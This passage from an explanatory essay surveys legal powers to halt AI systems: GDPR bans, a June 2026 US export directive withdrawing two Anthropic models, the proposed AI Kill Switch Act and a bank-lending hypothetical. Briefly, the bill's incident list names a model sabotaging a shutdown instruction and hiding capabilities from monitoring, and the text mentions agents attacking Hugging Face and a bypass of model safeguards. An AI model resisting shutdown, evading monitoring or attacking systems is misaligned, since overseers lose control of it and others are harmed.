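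Perez also left out laws that are not mainly about AI, some of which let authorities halt a system. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can temporarily or permanently ban an organisation from processing personal data. Italy's authority ordered a temporary restriction on ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about a month.

### The June 2026 directive

The United States government also used a law with a different purpose when it stopped two of Anthropic's models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued the order against foreign users. The order also covered Anthropic's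 foreign employees and led the company to withdraw both models from everyone.

The order was an export-control directive, a kind of measure meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The government cited national security but did not publish the directive, and it has still not stated the exact legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier had recognised the risks of advanced AI but gave nobody the power to halt a model.

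The government based its case on a demonstrated way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, writes that officials had concluded the safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. If the officials were right, it made sense to act before an attack, because withdrawing the model afterwards could not undo the damage.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

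Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the danger, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic's objection to the process is stronger. An export rule is also a poor fit for this danger, since an American could use the bypass as easily as a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, it could have obeyed the order while leaving the model available to American criminals.

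The restart was more orderly because the government checked Anthropic's new filter before the models returned. No statute required that check, so another government could skip it next time.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals

Lieu calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" and objects that it left no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office.

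Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The incidents include:

- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
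- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of a capability from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count as a loss of control. The bypass that prompted the June directive might not, because it was a way for people to misuse the model, and nobody had shown that the model had done anything harmful. The bill might therefore not have authorised that directive, which Lieu uses to argue for the bill.

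The bill connects halting with inspection, since developers would have to preserve the model and its operating data when the government ordered a stop. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The government would have five days to answer, and the company could then go to court. Perez points out that the order would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming.

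The bill went to a House subcommittee and has not become law. Later bills in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December 2026. In September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

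California has considered two other approaches. A 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any copies or variants under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill. Under the PAUSE Act, which legislators considered in 2026 but did not enact, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying if a user made two credible statements of crisis within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after a human moderator working for the chatbot's operator had reviewed the latest statement in context and decided what to do. Of all these proposals, the PAUSE Act came closest to interruptibility in the sense used here, because a person had to inspect the exchange before the chatbot could resume.

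### Who could have stopped the lending service?

Suppose the mix-up happens in Ireland in 2028, at a bank whose system is new enough for all the AI Act's duties to apply. The table shows what each party could do.

| Party | Halting the service | Seeing the records |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Can use the stop control | Can read the bank's logs, if the bank gives her access |
| Bank | Must suspend the service if it has reason to suspect a serious risk | Must keep the logs it controls |
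| Software firm | Must correct a system that breaks the Act, and if necessary disable or withdraw it | Depends largely on what the bank reports |
| Applicant | Can contest only her own refusal | Can get an explanation, but not the full logs |
| Financial supervisor | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall | Can demand documents |
| Data protection authority | Can ban the use of personal data | Can demand the information it needs |
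| Equality body | Cannot order a halt | Can get documents through the supervisor |

Several of these parties have the power to stop the service, but only the officer and her colleagues could stop it that morning. If the supervisor gave the bank the full 15 working days to correct the fault, the service could make another 72,000 decisions, running eight hours a day. Before December 2027 the AI Act would not require the bank to give the officer a stop control, although the data protection authority could already intervene.

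American applicants would have different rights. From January 2027, Colorado will let people who receive an adverse decision ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the bank, because its small scoring formula is far below the bill's thresholds.

EU law leaves the bank to decide much of what it does for people affected by the fault. The AI Act doesn't require it to trace them all and decide their applications again. The GDPR does require organisations to correct inaccurate personal data, which arguably includes a score based on another person's record, but correcting the score isn't enough to help a borrower who was approved for a loan they can't afford.

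The gaps are larger if an AI agent does the lending. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the technical help the provider needs to comply, but it doesn't require them to help one another stop the system. No instrument in Perez's survey covers the servers on which an agent runs. The bank would need contracts that require the payment service and the surveying firm to act on its stop orders. Otherwise, the noon payments could still go out after the officer had done everything the Act requires of her.

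The Act also sets no test for restarting. If the officer switched the service back on at 10:35 without finding the mix-up, the bank would have broken Article 26(5) only if it still had reason to suspect a risk.
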